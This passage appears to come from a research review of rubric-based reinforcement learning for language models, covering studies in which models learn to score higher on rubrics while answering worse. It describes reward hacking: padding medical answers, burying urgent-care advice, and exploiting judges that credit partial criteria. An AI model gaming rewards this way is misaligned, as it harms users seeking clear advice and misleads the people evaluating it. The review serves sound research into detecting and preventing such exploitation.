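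Raising the weight of the advice from 5 to 8 would also put the responses in the right order, with scores of 10/18 and 11/18. But grouping changes the incentives in another way. Suppose the model gives the advice in 5% of its responses and includes each of the three minor items in 90%, independently of one another. If the criteria are separate, making the advice ten percentage points more common adds 0.033 to the average reward, and doing the same for one minor item adds 0.007. With grouping, the advice adds 0.039 and the minor item only 0.002, because the minor item usually adds nothing to the reward without the advice.

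The seven minor items outside the group still earn a point each, so a model can keep raising its score by adding them, even if the answer becomes too long to be useful.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on medical questions whose rubrics had roughly 30 criteria each. After training, it measured coverage, the model's score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each prompt. It also measured appropriateness, the model's score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. These include, for example, whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

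| Training method | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Separate criteria, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Separate criteria, with critical ones weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
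| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Standard rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria.

The study proposes a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. It also adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response would delay urgent care. The model trained with ProRubric answered the fever message in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. On average, though, its answers were still 9,800 characters long and scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model's.

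Requiring every criterion in a group to hold wasn't essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, and giving the original checklist one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. None of these methods scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the fall in appropriateness:

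- **Length:** Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness.
- **Evaluation judge:** A judge from another company ranked eleven models in nearly the same order, although it gave much lower scores and put simple grouping slightly ahead of ProRubric.
- **Distance from the starting model:** A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than two points.
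- **Training data:** A model that learned to imitate example responses from the same rubric dataset reached 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model.

Rubrics may also be useful for choosing training examples. A model trained to imitate responses that each had the highest rubric score of six candidates matched ProRubric on coverage. In this case, the criteria worked better for choosing examples than as a reward to maximise. However, the imitating model did worse than ProRubric on medical exam questions and difficult science questions.

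A larger model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5 when the criteria were summed and to 45.8 with ProRubric. Language models scored both measures, so the results depend on how well those judges reflect medical opinion. On responses that physicians had also graded, the main judge's agreement score with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

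### Other subjects

The damage was much smaller outside medicine. To compare subjects, the study used four general criteria, including whether a response answers the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows how training changed the smaller model's score on these criteria.

| Subject | Separate criteria, added up | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
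| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

One reason is that medical rubrics often give credit for just mentioning something. Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases.

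It is unclear whether the science answers got worse, because two judges disagreed when they compared answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided, and the other in only 1%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently. Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

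The average across seven benchmarks also rose, from 39.2 for the untrained model to 45.6 with separate criteria and 46.9 with ProRubric. Adding up criteria can therefore improve results on average but still do serious harm where one part of an answer matters far more than the rest.

### Missing criteria and mistaken judges

A few months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics left out important ways an answer can fail.

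*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that how the criteria are combined matters more than whether some are missing, because grouping them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points without changing their wording. But another of its experiments supports the missing-criteria explanation. Adding a criterion to every rubric for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the user raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, even when the criterion scores were still added up. The same criterion raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall score. The two explanations are therefore compatible. This evidence is somewhat circular, though, because the added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure the improvement.

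Judges also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical prompts, all three rejected 39% of the weak judge's new marks early in training and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores eventually fell with the weak judge but kept rising with the stronger one.

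The most common error, which accounted for 33% of about 53,000 mistaken credits, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. This is a problem for ProRubric, which asks the judge for one verdict on a group of requirements. A developer could instead collect a verdict on each requirement and have a program check whether all of them are met, but the judge would then have to get every verdict right.

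Averaging across several judges, like averaging across an ensemble of reward models, may not remove errors they share. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

Other researchers are trying to make this kind of exploitation easier to study or prevent. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give judges known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria during training so that the model can't optimise for one fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

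### Criteria as evidence of one quality

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Their version, Rubric Response Theory, treats a response as the student and the criteria as the questions. The probability that a response of quality z meets criterion j is

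P(criterion j is met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and aⱼ measures how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the wording of the criterion. The reward is the most probable value of z, given all the verdicts and a starting assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

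For example, suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each has an a of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A response that meets the two easier criteria gets a reward of 0.34, while one that meets the two harder criteria gets 0.25. An unweighted sum would give both 2/3. The second response scores lower because missing the easiest criterion is strong evidence of low quality.

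With Qwen3.5-4B, this method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points more than the weighted sum did, on average across four datasets. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues ran each version only once, so these small differences are uncertain. The typical response was shorter than with the weighted sum for every model and dataset, which may mean the method encourages less padding. But the main result measures coverage, and in the medical experiments above, coverage rose while appropriateness fell.

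The method also assumes that every criterion is a sign of the same underlying quality, so it treats the rubric as evidence about one reward rather than as a collection of separate rewards. That assumption is reasonable when the criteria check different steps of one solution. It is less so when they conflict, as thoroughness and brevity often do, or when they represent people with different values.

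### Giving credit to parts of a response

Ordinary GRPO uses a single number to make every word in a response more or less likely. Suppose a response to the parent gives the urgent-care advice, as half of the group's responses do, but misses four minor items that three-quarters of the group include. All the responses get the same verdicts on the other six items. Relative to the group's average, the advice raises the response's score by 5 × (1 − 0.5)/15 = 0.17, and the four missing items lower it by 4 × 0.75/15 = 0.20. The total is slightly negative, so training makes the whole response less likely, including the advice.

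In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the credit or blame for each criterion separate and assign more of it to the relevant words. To find these words, they compare the model's predictions for each next word with and without the criterion in the prompt. The words where the predictions change most receive the largest share. In the example, the advice could then become more likely even though the response as a whole scored below average.

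*CoCA* tested its method on Qwen3-8B with seven medical and scientific benchmarks. The average score was 55.3% before training, 60.3% after standard rubric training and 64.5% after *CoCA* training. Assigning the same amounts of credit to randomly shuffled positions lowered the score to 53.1%, so it matters which words receive the credit. On medical prompts, the model trained with *CoCA* met 46% of the criteria it had originally failed, compared with 37% after standard training, and failed fewer of those it had originally met.

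Most of the benefit came from locating the one or two criteria with the largest credit or blame in each response. The other criteria still contributed to the reward, but their credit was spread evenly over the whole response. Locating them too added no more than half a point.

This is the best evidence here that separate criteria can be useful after scoring, because a single overall score could not identify which words had met which requirement. However, Zhu and colleagues don't report how *CoCA* affects appropriateness. *CoCA* still adds up the scores for each criterion, so a model can earn credit for unnecessary material, and more precise credit might even help it learn which additions raise its score.

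### Which criteria improve

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model on 321 prompts and checked its progress on 81 others. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. On the other 81, it rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795 after 25 steps, then fell to 0.629.

Models improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and factual accuracy. A model can learn to use the requested format on every prompt, but it may need new knowledge for each factual criterion. An average score can hide this difference, while a separate verdict on each criterion shows which problems remain.

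Unlike in the medical case, the reward itself fell during the late decline, which looks more like unstable training than successful exploitation of the rubric. The early gain is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best checkpoint and measured its score on the same 81 prompts, and when a different judge graded new responses, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

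They found a similar pattern when they used rubric feedback to revise an agent's instructions without training the model. The agent's task was to review scientific papers, and the feedback described which criteria its reviews had failed, much as a person's written comments would. One revision raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85. But the share of reviews that met the conciseness criterion fell to 50%, compared with 100% under expert-written instructions. Between 40% and 60% of the revised agent's reviews also still contained invented details.

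A brevity criterion may not prevent padding, because the judge has to recognise padding to penalise it. In a separate test on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash identified 14 of the 20 responses labelled too short but only 2 of the 14 labelled too long.
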